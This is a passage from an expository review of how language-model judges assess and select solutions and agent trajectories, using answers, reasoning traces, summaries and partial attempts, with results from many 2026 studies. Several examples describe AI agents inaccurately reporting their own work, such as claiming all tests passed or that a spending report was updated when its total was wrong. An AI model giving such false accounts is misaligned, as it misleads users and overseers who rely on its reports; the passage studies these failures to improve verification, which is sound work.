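Taşaltı and colleagues ran a test much like the swap test on 2026 models, but showed the judges one solution at a time. Changing a number in the middle of the working barely affected the judges' verdicts, but changing only the final answer cut acceptance from 93% to 18% for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and from 98% to 34% for Qwen3.6. The third judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, still accepted 71% of solutions with a changed final answer.

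A judge can notice a changed final answer by finding that it is wrong or by seeing that it doesn't match the working. To separate these two checks, Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the correct value with the same wrong one wherever it appeared, so that the working and the answer agreed. Acceptance rose from 18% to 25% for V4-Flash and from 34% to 54% for Qwen3.6.

For Qwen3.6, a good part of the effect came from the mismatch between working and answer. When the two agreed, wrong solutions looked better supported and the judge accepted more of them. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that this agreement dominates both judges' verdicts. That seems too strong for V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the wrong solutions when the mismatch was gone. It must have identified most of the wrong answers another way, perhaps by solving the problem or by detecting the step where the wrong value first appeared.

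These results are nearly the opposite of those from 2024, when changing the final answers usually didn't change the verdict. The current judges are reasoning models that can often solve the problem themselves, which may be why they rely so heavily on the final answer. The tests also differ. In the older ones, judges chose between two solutions whose final answers had been swapped with each other, not replaced with a near miss.

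A judge can also accept a solution that contains reasoning but no final answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the reference answer, with a rule-based checker. Inspection showed that GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted ten responses that the checker rejected. Eight of them stopped mid-reasoning and gave no final answer.

### Asking about the steps directly

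A judge that misses a faulty step may still find it if the prompt asks a narrower question. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 model-written solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps.

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini each received the steps up to and including the altered one, and judged whether that last step followed. They caught 83% to 95% of the altered steps, but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original steps.

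When the judges read the whole solution and had to find the faulty step themselves, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions. But they also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the originals, which had no errors. By the formula for converting acceptance rates into pairwise accuracy, these judges would prefer the original to the altered version in 67% to 77% of pairs, compared with 83% to 91% when they knew which step to assess.

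So these judges could use the working, even though Taşaltı and colleagues' newer judges seemed to ignore a changed number in it. The alterations explain some of the difference, because a step that contradicts the previous one is a more serious error than a single wrong digit. The prompt probably matters too. The narrower prompt made the judge assess a particular inference without seeing the final answer, so a correct answer couldn't affect its judgment.

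Judges were much worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed up to 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution (6 of 13 steps in a typical solution) and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. The average rating stayed around 3. They suggest that the judges treated smooth text as complete.

### Adding the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is often far longer than the response, and contains false starts as well as the working that led to the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tests how seeing the trace affects a judge's assessments. The judge assesses one answer at a time, first with only the question and the final answer, then with the trace as well.

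The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first. "Uncertain" counts as a rejection even when the judge doesn't know whether the answer is correct, so anything that removes its doubts will raise acceptance.

One of the mathematics tests uses GSM8K, the set of school problems. Qwen3-8B wrote 500 answers, of which 94% were correct, and then judged them itself. Showing it the trace raised its acceptance rate from 74% to 99% and its agreement with the ground truth from 75% to 95%. A judge that accepted every answer would score 94%, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the trace helped the model detect errors. Of the 30 wrong answers, it accepted 12 without the trace and 26 with it.

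A balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers from MATH500, a collection of competition problems, avoids this difficulty. In each table cell, the first number is for the final answer alone and the second is with the trace. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Agreement with ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
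| Qwen3-8B | 62 → 70 | 37 → 59 | 68% → 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66 → 70 | 24 → 61 | 80% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 68 | 52 → 49 | 53% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70 → 70 | 58 → 61 | 59% → 56% |
| GPT-4o | 65 → 62 | 1 → 6 | 96% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 → 55 | 49 → 38 | 64% → 62% |

The results for the two Qwen judges fit the explanation that a trace makes any answer look well supported. Once they saw the trace, they accepted all the correct answers but also most of the incorrect ones, and became much less accurate. The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the other explanation. With the trace, it accepted 12 more correct answers and three fewer incorrect ones, so the trace must have given it some real evidence.

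Neither explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted fewer answers of both kinds when shown the trace, perhaps because a trace contains hesitations and discarded attempts even when the answer is right. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost everything in either case.

The model that wrote the trace also matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 478 of 500 GSM8K problems correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 274 of these correct answers without the traces and 422 with them, while the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 3 to 6 of 22. GPT-4o accepted 469 correct answers instead of 315, but also 16 wrong ones instead of 5. The traces helped both judges recognize correct answers, but they also led GPT-4o to accept most of the wrong answers it had rejected without them.

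There are too few wrong answers here to compare the two judges precisely. The results can't be converted into pairwise accuracy, because there is only one candidate answer per problem. If the judge saw a pair of answers with their traces, some of the general increase in acceptance would cancel out, and the judge could look for where the traces diverge. A judge that reasoned before its verdict might also rely less on the candidate's working, since it could compare that working with its own.

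### Traces on factual questions

On factual questions, a trace mostly shows what the model remembers and how sure it seems, because the answer can't be derived the way a mathematical one can. The same study used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of them correctly.

Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of these answers without the trace and 88% with it, and its agreement with the ground truth fell from 58% to 33%. Stronger judges did better with the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%, and its agreement rose from 76% to 84%. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern, with agreement rising from 63% to 76%.

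Better-written traces reversed this advantage. On answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, 46% of which were correct, GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 53% to 92% when it saw the traces, and its agreement fell from 88% to 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement fell from 90% to 56%. The traces evidently made wrong answers more convincing.

To test how much the flow of the text matters, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Placed at the start of a trace, they lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, the effect was much smaller when the sentences came at the end.

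The researchers inserted the sentences after the answers had been produced, so the answers were exactly as reliable as before. The sentences also contain no information about the answer, so the judges must have been reacting to how the trace read. A person might also reasonably take unrelated facts about the solar system at the start of an answer as a sign that something had gone wrong.

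## Can a judge choose correctly from summaries?

A reasoning trace usually fits in a judge's prompt, but a coding agent's trajectory, the record of all its steps, may not. In the tasks that Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) study in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, an attempt can take hundreds of steps and hundreds of thousands of tokens, so two trajectories may not fit in one prompt and eight almost certainly won't.

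Choosing well among agents' attempts could substantially raise their success rate. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Buvanesh and colleagues found that pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) was higher than pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt succeeds) by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1. To make the choice manageable, researchers often have a model summarize each trajectory and let the judge compare the summaries.

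### What a summary can leave out

Suppose an agent has to write a function that lists old backups for deletion. It should list every backup more than 30 days old, but never the newest one. The agent writes this:

```python
def to_delete(backups, today):
    ordered = sorted(backups, key=lambda b: b.date)
    keep = ordered[0]
    return [b for b in ordered
            if b is not keep and (today - b.date).days > 30]
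```

Sorting by date puts the oldest backup first, so the third line keeps the wrong one. It should use `ordered[-1]`. With backups 40, 50 and 60 days old, the function lists the two newest for deletion and keeps the oldest.

A model might summarize this attempt as "sorts the backups by date, sets the newest aside, and returns the others if they are more than 30 days old". This describes the agent's plan, which is right. A judge couldn't tell from it that the program is wrong, because the same sentence would fit a correct program equally well.

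The agent may also be wrong about its own results. Suppose it runs the tests in two batches, the first ending with one failure and the second with "12 passed", and notices only the last line. If the same model then writes the summary, it may state that all tests passed. A judge with the full record could find the failure, but a judge with only the summary cannot check the false claim. If the summary of the other, correct attempt mentions a failing test unrelated to the task, the judge may well prefer the faulty attempt.

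*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside programming. A user asked a personal assistant to track February's spending and update a report, and the assistant replied that it had done so. The report gave the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

One precaution is to forbid the summarizer from judging whether the agent's work was correct. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), the summarizer must describe only observable actions and edits. Its summaries have four fields: the goal, the files and other context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. The ban on judging should keep out "all tests passed" as a conclusion, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve the `[0]` in the backup function.

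Another option is to shorten the record by fixed rules. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deletes the agent's thoughts, keeps its actions word for word, cuts off long tool outputs, and adds counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit. The faulty line would survive because it is part of an action, but the line reporting the failed test might be lost if it came late in a long output. The paper uses these records to compare attempts that either all passed or all failed, so its results don't give an accuracy for pairs in which one attempt passed and the other failed.

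### Recursive Tournament Voting

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, choose among attempts with a knockout tournament between summaries, which they call Recursive Tournament Voting (RTV). One model does all the work:

1. It attempts the task 16 times, each time in a separate environment.
2. It turns each trajectory into a structured summary of the attempt's main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures. It leaves out low-value detail such as repeated terminal output.
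3. It compares the summaries in pairs, with the task description in view. It votes eight times on each pair, and the attempt with more votes goes through to the next round.
4. It repeats the comparisons with the winners until one attempt remains.

With 16 attempts, the tournament has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so it needs 120 votes as well as the 16 summaries. The only test results the judge sees are those the agent produced itself.

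The summaries can be specific. In a second part of the method, the model reads four of them before it tries the task again. On one Django task, they included the faulty line's number and the exact replacement, `pieces[-1]`, the kind of detail that the summary of the backup function left out. On a task from the mathematics library SymPy, all four summaries described the same repair to one function. The only attempt that had passed also changed a second function. Its summary included that change, and the model used it in the new attempt.

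Kim and colleagues compared the summaries with full trajectories, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that require changes to real code repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has tasks such as setting up a web server. Summaries led to better final choices with both models on both benchmarks. The advantage was clearest in the last round, when most of the easy comparisons were over.

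Kim and colleagues explain that full trajectories are too long and noisy to compare reliably. That is plausible, but some of the benefit may come from the extra reading the model does when it summarizes each attempt on its own before comparing it with another. Once the two tournaments pick different winners, they also stop comparing the same pairs, so the later rounds don't isolate the effect of using summaries.

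A judge could also see the final code change instead of a summary or the full trajectory. The change is often short enough to include in full, and it contains the faulty line. Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether a judge would do better with it.

Comparing summaries in pairs worked better than comparing them in groups of four or eight, or all 16 at once. More votes per comparison also helped, though the gains were smaller beyond eight votes.

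### What selection achieves on its own

RTV raised Sonnet's score from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench. A perfect judge would have reached 83.4% and 67.0%, Sonnet's pass@16 on the two benchmarks. RTV achieved about 39% of the possible improvement on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on Terminal-Bench.

The choice mattered only on tasks with both passing and failing attempts, which were 259 SWE-bench tasks and 38 of the 88 Terminal-Bench tasks. The overall scores imply that a random choice would pick a passing attempt on about 69% of those SWE-bench tasks, and that RTV did so on 81%. On those Terminal-Bench tasks, the rates were about 39% and 71%.

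Kim and colleagues also report the judge's pairwise accuracy from summaries, with each verdict based on eight votes. The figures are percentages from each model's first 16 attempts.

| Model | SWE-bench, first round | SWE-bench, last round | SWE-bench, all rounds | Terminal-Bench, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69.1 | 55.6 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 80.7 |
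| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.3 | 82.3 |

The table can't show which models are better judges, because each one judged its own attempts from its own summaries. But all four did much better on Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues suggest that terminal tasks often leave direct evidence of success in command output, whereas the success of a software repair can depend on a subtle difference in code and on hidden tests. A summary can more easily record that a server returned a page than everything about a code change that a hidden test might check.

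Faulty labels probably lower the SWE-bench figures as well, since some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audit found.

Accuracy on SWE-bench fell in the last round for three of the four models, to little better than guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because the last round has only one pair per task, and many of those pairs don't contain one correct and one faulty attempt. One would still expect a drop, because a faulty attempt that has survived three rounds probably has a convincing summary.

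### The rise from 70.9% to 77.6%

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that Claude 4.5 Opus improved from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified. This includes a refinement stage, in which the model makes new attempts after reading summaries of old ones:

| Stage | Passing attempts |
| --- | --- |
| First 16 attempts, average | 70.9% |
| Four attempts kept by RTV, average | 75.0% |
| 16 new attempts made with those four summaries, average | 76.0% |
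| Final attempt chosen by RTV | 77.6% |

The final choice added only 1.6 points. After refinement, Opus had both passing and failing attempts on just 56 tasks, down from 218, so the judge's choice could affect the result on far fewer tasks.

For Sonnet, most of the improvement comes from selection alone. The full procedure raised its score to 75.6% on SWE-bench and 56.8% on Terminal-Bench, about two points higher than RTV without refinement, but required another 16 attempts per task.

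After a bad selection, refinement can also leave a task with no passing attempts. When all four summaries given to Opus came from passing attempts, 99.2% of its new attempts passed, compared with 0.1% when none did. Some of this difference reflects task difficulty, but the number of tasks with no passing attempt rose from 73 to 94 after refinement. The number on which every attempt passed rose more, from 209 to 350, so the average pass rate still improved.

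The judge was less accurate the second time. On pairs of refined SWE-bench attempts, Opus chose correctly 58.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.3%, which is no better than guessing. Many calls to Gemini's servers failed in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which may have lowered its score. The refined attempts may also have been harder to tell apart because they drew on the same four summaries.

### Choosing among eight attempts with SCORPIO

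Buvanesh and colleagues tested SCORPIO, their method of scoring candidates in random groups, on agents by using summaries of the agents' attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then scored the summaries in groups of four. More scoring improved selection accuracy at first, but accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

The test was not repeated with full trajectories, so we can't attribute the gap to the summaries. Judges also fall short of pass@8 when they read solutions directly. When gpt-oss-20b chose among eight of its own solutions with V1-Infer, it scored roughly 5 points below pass@8 on LiveCodeBench v6, where it saw the code, and 6 points below on HMMT, where it saw the written answer. The gap with Gemini is larger, but the model, tasks and selection method are different.

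### Letting the judge search the record

A judge can look up what it needs in trajectories kept outside its prompt, instead of reading everything or relying on a summary. Lee and colleagues' AggAgent starts with the task and a few statistics about each of eight trajectories, such as the number of steps. It can then use tools to fetch the final answers, search a trajectory for keywords, and read a chosen range of steps in full. It typically compares the final answers first, then checks the points on which they disagree.

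Lee and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that used the same model. One gave the model only the eight final answers, and the other gave it a summary of each trajectory. The tasks involved searching for information rather than programming. The table averages three benchmarks with one short answer per question and two that ask for long written answers. It leaves out a sixth, whose answers are lists.

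| Model | Short: final answers | Short: summaries | Short: AggAgent | Long: final answers | Long: summaries | Long: AggAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 52.3 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.9 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 32.9 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Most of AggAgent's advantage over summaries comes from the long answers, where summaries did worse than the final answers alone. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the detail that summaries lose. On the short answers, which are closer to a choice between a right and a wrong solution, AggAgent beat summaries by only 1.3 to 2 points, or six to nine questions out of 455.

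These scores do not strictly measure selection accuracy, because the model writes a new answer that may combine several attempts. That answer can be right even when all eight attempts were wrong. AggAgent exceeded pass@8 on one of the short-answer benchmarks when the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 combined GLM-4.7-Flash's attempts.

The difference in cost is clearer. Combining eight attempts with AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of producing them. Using summaries added 41%, because a model had to read every trajectory in full to write the summaries. Using only the final answers added 3.7%.

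Sanayei and colleagues built SAURON, a system that checks one attempt at a time against a list of criteria. It can query both the trajectory and the final state, meaning the files and data that the agent left behind. One model searches for evidence and writes specific claims about it, such as "the saved total is $1,147". A separate check compares each claim with its source, and SAURON accepts a verdict only if claims that passed the check support it. A smaller model writes a short outline of the task, the "gist", to guide the search, but SAURON can't use the gist as evidence.

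Parts of the system were removed in turn, and each version was tested with GPT-5.6 Sol on 860 criteria. The score is F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the judge finds with the share of its objections that are right. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Version | F1 compared with the full system (0.96) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the trajectory | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole trajectory in the prompt | +0.01 | 3.03× |
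| No gist | 0.00 | 1.15× |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60× |

The trajectory clearly helped the judge, but reading selected parts of it gave nearly all the benefit. Putting the whole trajectory in the prompt didn't hurt accuracy here, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But these trajectories were shorter, with a median of 53 recorded events in the main data set, and the judge had only one to read. The gist made the search more efficient and had no measurable effect on accuracy, so we can't tell from this ablation how well a judge would do with the gist alone.

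Another of their tests is closer to the problem of agents' false reports. They inserted faults into some attempts and left matching attempts unchanged. A simpler judge that saw only the agent's final response flagged the unchanged attempts more often (68%) than the faulty ones (51%). With the full trajectory, it flagged 84% of the faulty attempts and 13% of the unchanged ones. SAURON flagged 97% and 2%, respectively.

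Even with the full trajectory, the simpler judge did badly when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state. It flagged the unchanged attempts much more often than the faulty ones. A full record of the agent's actions doesn't help if the judge accepts the agent's account of the result without checking it.

These are personal-assistant tasks, but Sanayei and colleagues also tested SAURON on 31 recorded attempts at software repairs. It located 43% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 21% for a judge that read each record in a single pass. Even a judge that can search the record freely will often miss where a coding attempt went wrong.

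### The same candidates with a different view

The most direct test would give a judge pairs of code or mathematics solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and change only whether it reads the solutions or summaries of them. No published study seems to have done this. The closest experiments either use human preferences as the ground truth or assess one program at a time.

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, used 1,500 pairs of ordinary text answers with known human preferences. In one version, the judge listed evidence from both answers and chose between them in the same call. In another, the first call listed the strengths and errors of both answers without naming a winner, and a second call chose from those notes alone. In a third, the notes on each answer were written separately, as RTV's summaries are, before the final choice.

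| Judge | Both answers in view | Notes on the pair | Separate notes on each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 69.2% |

The figures are rates of agreement with the human preference. Agreement was about the same (75.3% and 75.8%) whether or not the judge took notes, as long as it could still see the answers. Agreement fell when the notes replaced the answers. In the last two versions, the final judge couldn't see the original question either, which may explain some of the drop.

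Order effects were also larger when the models judged from notes on the pair. Swapping the order of the answers changed Claude's verdict on 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% in an ordinary comparison, and GPT-5's on 15.9%, up from 8.3%. Singh suggests that the notes may preserve a bias from the order in which the first call read the answers. The second call can't correct it without the originals.

Singh's material is very different from Kim and colleagues', which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. A typical pair of answers in Singh's three data sets is between 1,000 and 3,100 characters long, which a model can easily read in full, so shortening it can only lose information. A summary of a long trajectory also loses information, but it may help if the judge would otherwise overlook the important parts.

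Selecting excerpts may be a safer way to shorten material than rewriting it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that checks answers against a source document. When the judge saw only the relevant 11% of the source, in the original sentences, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw everything. When it received a text version of a graph of the evidence, it found 97.9% but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as with the full source. To shorten code by selection, someone has to know which parts are relevant.

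In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed a reviewer different information about the same programs. Coding agents had produced 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol first compared these with reference solutions and listed 882 problems, then reviewed them again without the references. It always had the final code change and the rest of the repository.

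| What the reviewer saw besides the code | Listed problems found |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% |
| The agent's messages | 29.0% |
| A map of the trajectory with links to the evidence | 30.4% |

Luo and colleagues tried six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and the full trajectory helped in only four. The shorter views helped more on average, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that raw trajectories are hard to use. But Luo and colleagues provided the shorter views in addition to the code. Their figures count only the problems found, so they don't measure whether false alarms also increased.

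The agent's messages were useful even when they were wrong. In one task, an agent extending a Python library that converts raw data into objects wrote that its new code would still call any conversion function a developer had registered. That claim led the reviewer to test it by registering a function that always returns 999. The new code returned 1, showing that the claim was false. A judge that couldn't run the code might have accepted the claim as evidence that the feature worked.

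## Can a judge choose correctly from truncated or unfinished solutions?

Unlike a summary, which covers the whole attempt, a truncated solution is missing a part that may contain the mistake or the answer. The judge's conclusion should also depend on why the text stops.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3, and a model writes:

1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
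2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. 50 + 33 = 83.
4. This counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the answer is 83 − 16 = 67.

The answer is correct. Now suppose a judge sees only the first three lines.

If the model finished its solution and a researcher hid line 4, the right verdict is "correct". But the judge can't determine this from the first three lines, because the hidden line could also have been "so the answer is 83". If both candidates in a mixed pair began with these three lines and differed only in the fourth, no judge could do better than chance.

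If the model reached its length limit after line 3, no line is hidden from the judge. The judge should reject the response because it never answers the question, even though all three lines are true.

If the model is still writing, the judge has to predict whether it will subtract the 16. A model that rarely detects double counting is less likely to do this, so it helps to tell the judge which model is writing. A prompt in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives the judge the size of the model solving the problem (8 billion parameters) and its average success rate on the data set (29%).

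### Dropping weak attempts before they finish

Good forecasts would save money, because a model could abandon an attempt that is likely to fail. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with SCORPIO, the method that also scores complete solutions in random groups:

1. The model starts 8, 32 or 128 attempts at a problem and writes up to 2,048 tokens of each.
2. It sets aside any finished solutions. Acting as the judge, it then reads the unfinished attempts in random groups of four and scores each from 1 to 10 for its chance of success. It does this three times with new groups and averages the scores.
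3. It drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the unfinished attempts and continues the rest.
4. After four rounds of writing, scoring and dropping, it completes the remaining attempts. It then scores all the finished solutions and picks the best.

If none of the 128 attempts finishes early, 41 are left after the fourth round, each 8,192 tokens long out of a permitted 64,000. The judge sees the working written so far. The prompt instructs it to check the steps and treat agreement or disagreement between attempts as evidence, and not to solve the problem itself.

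Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with two other methods. ThinkPRM is a process reward model, trained to score the steps of a solution as well as its result, and it reads one attempt at a time. DeepConf calculates confidence from the probabilities that the solving model assigned to its own tokens, and stops attempts with low confidence, without using a judge. Because DeepConf needs no extra model calls, the researchers started twice as many attempts with it to make the total computation more similar.

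On LiveCodeBench v6, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 10 points higher than the better rival's when gpt-oss-20b wrote the solutions, and 12 points higher when Qwen3.5-4B did. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, SCORPIO and DeepConf were about equally accurate, whichever model wrote the solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that confidence is a good enough guide when a model already solves most of the problems. They attribute ThinkPRM's poor results on code to its training on mathematics. To limit computation, they also had ThinkPRM score attempts much less often than its developers did, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

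*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also found that confidence does relatively well on AIME problems, though it tested predictions about finished answers. The paper's method matched or beat DeepConf and the other alternatives in eight of ten tests on a 2026 mathematics contest and a set of olympiad science problems. Its lead was smaller on AIME 2025.

SCORPIO's results measure how often the selected solution was correct, not how often the judge was right about an unfinished attempt. Some of the 10-point gain on code may come from the last step, where the methods choose among finished solutions in different ways. SCORPIO has the judge score them. DeepConf can use a majority vote weighted by confidence in mathematics, but voting is impossible for code, so it picks the surviving program with the highest confidence. SCORPIO was ahead of DeepConf on code but level with it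 on AIME, where DeepConf could vote.

Buvanesh and colleagues report no test in which attempts are dropped at random and the rest are then scored, which would show how much the early scores contribute. Random dropping would do little harm when many attempts are correct, but if only one of 128 were correct, it would remain after four random rounds about 32% of the time.

With 128 starting attempts, scoring the unfinished ones three times per round instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points on every benchmark, for both models. This is the best evidence that the early scores help.

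Judging unfinished answers can also make the result worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used judges with a marking scheme on medical and scientific questions. Choosing among 4 to 40 complete answers beat taking a single answer in all 32 comparisons, but choosing which partial answers to continue was less reliable. On the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 without any selection. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, Llama scored 40.5 when the judge kept one of four partial answers at each step, and 51.0 when the judge kept five of 20.

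If a method keeps only one of four attempts, a single bad forecast can eliminate the best answer. SCORPIO keeps three quarters of the unfinished attempts each time, so it can tolerate more mistakes. Another model graded the long answers in this test, so the scores measure quality more than correctness.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

A direct test would show a judge the first tenth, quarter or half of each of two attempts, one correct and one incorrect, and report how often it picks the correct one at each length. No such results seem to exist for code or mathematics, but some studies have measured related things.

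*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used a reward model to assign numerical scores to chat responses to 50 prompts as the responses grew longer. The correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. This shows only that the model's early scores resemble its later ones, since a model that consistently gave wrong answers higher scores could produce equally high correlations.

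*Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor to monitor agents on tool-use tasks from two benchmarks, Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, and to stop a run once it was confident enough that the run would succeed or fail. The paper checked these predictions against the real outcomes.

| Confidence required | Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Correct forecasts among these | Steps saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
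| 90% | Tau2-Bench | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| 90% | BFCLv3 | 37% | 90% | 16% |

Lowering the required confidence to 80% roughly doubled the savings, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77%. The predictor was somewhat overconfident, since forecasts made with at least 80% confidence should be right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy was probably even lower on the runs it didn't stop, where its confidence stayed below 80%.

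A predictor can also do well by recognising hard tasks, but this doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports that in four large collections of coding-agent runs, roughly 71% to 82% of the variation in outcomes lies between tasks (an intraclass correlation of 0.71 to 0.82). Most of what a predictor could learn from these collections is therefore about the task rather than the particular attempt.

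Accuracy figures for partial solutions of different lengths may not be comparable. *Continue or Restart?* evaluates predictions after a fixed number of tokens and includes only runs that are still going at that point. Later checkpoints therefore exclude the shorter runs, so a change in accuracy may reflect the different mix of runs as well as the extra text.

Some judges see only part of an unfinished attempt. With a prompt in *StopLoss* (2026), the judge sees only a coding agent's most recent steps and estimates the probability that the final code will fail the hidden tests. If the agent misread the task at the start, the judge might see only competent work on the wrong problem.

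### A mistake may not matter

A judge that finds a mistake in an unfinished attempt still has to decide whether the model will recover from it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from different points in failed attempts to estimate the chance of success from each. They compared these estimates with labels from people or language models marking the agent's "first mistake".

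For 66% of the labels, the chance of success didn't drop at the step the judge had marked as a mistake, and only 7 of 188 labels identified the decisive step. Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step the judge had marked lowered success by 3 to 8 points, even though the judge may have been right that the step was a mistake.

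Correct steps can also be useless. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure what they call prefix gain:

prefix gain = solve rate with the partial solution − solve rate without it.

They calculate the solve rates with a group of small models. If these models solved the counting problem 60% of the time on their own and 80% after reading lines 1 to 3, those lines would have a gain of 20 points. A true but irrelevant opening line would have a gain of about zero, although a judge that checks only correctness would accept it. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to rank partial solutions by their gain, and report that it helped choose among solutions and guide searches in mathematics.

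Using a larger model may not make forecasts much better. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the average success of several continuations of a partial mathematics solution. The models gave a single number without reasoning first, and the larger ones were not much more accurate. The paper suggests that reliable forecasts may require the model to reason about the partial solution first.

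### Choosing an agent's next step

A judge can compare possible next steps instead of forecasting the outcome of a whole attempt. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this for coding agents. It scores the action the agent proposes, such as a file edit or a command. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the judge picks the highest-scoring one.

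SWE-Verifier learned from actions that the researchers had run in real coding environments. GPT-5.6 saw the alternative actions with their immediate results and scored them. When SWE-Verifier scores a new action, the agent hasn't carried it out yet, so SWE-Verifier has to predict the result.

The table shows the share of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that two agents solved, with the cost relative to using no judge.

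| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Agent's own model compares three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Agent's own model picks from three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

SWE-Verifier generated alternative actions at fewer than 4% of steps. Comparing actions at every step barely helped, perhaps because the alternatives are usually about equally good. In an earlier test with MiniMax-M2.7, checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work gave 76.6%, compared with 76.0% for checking every step. Checking at regular intervals helped less, so timing seems to matter.

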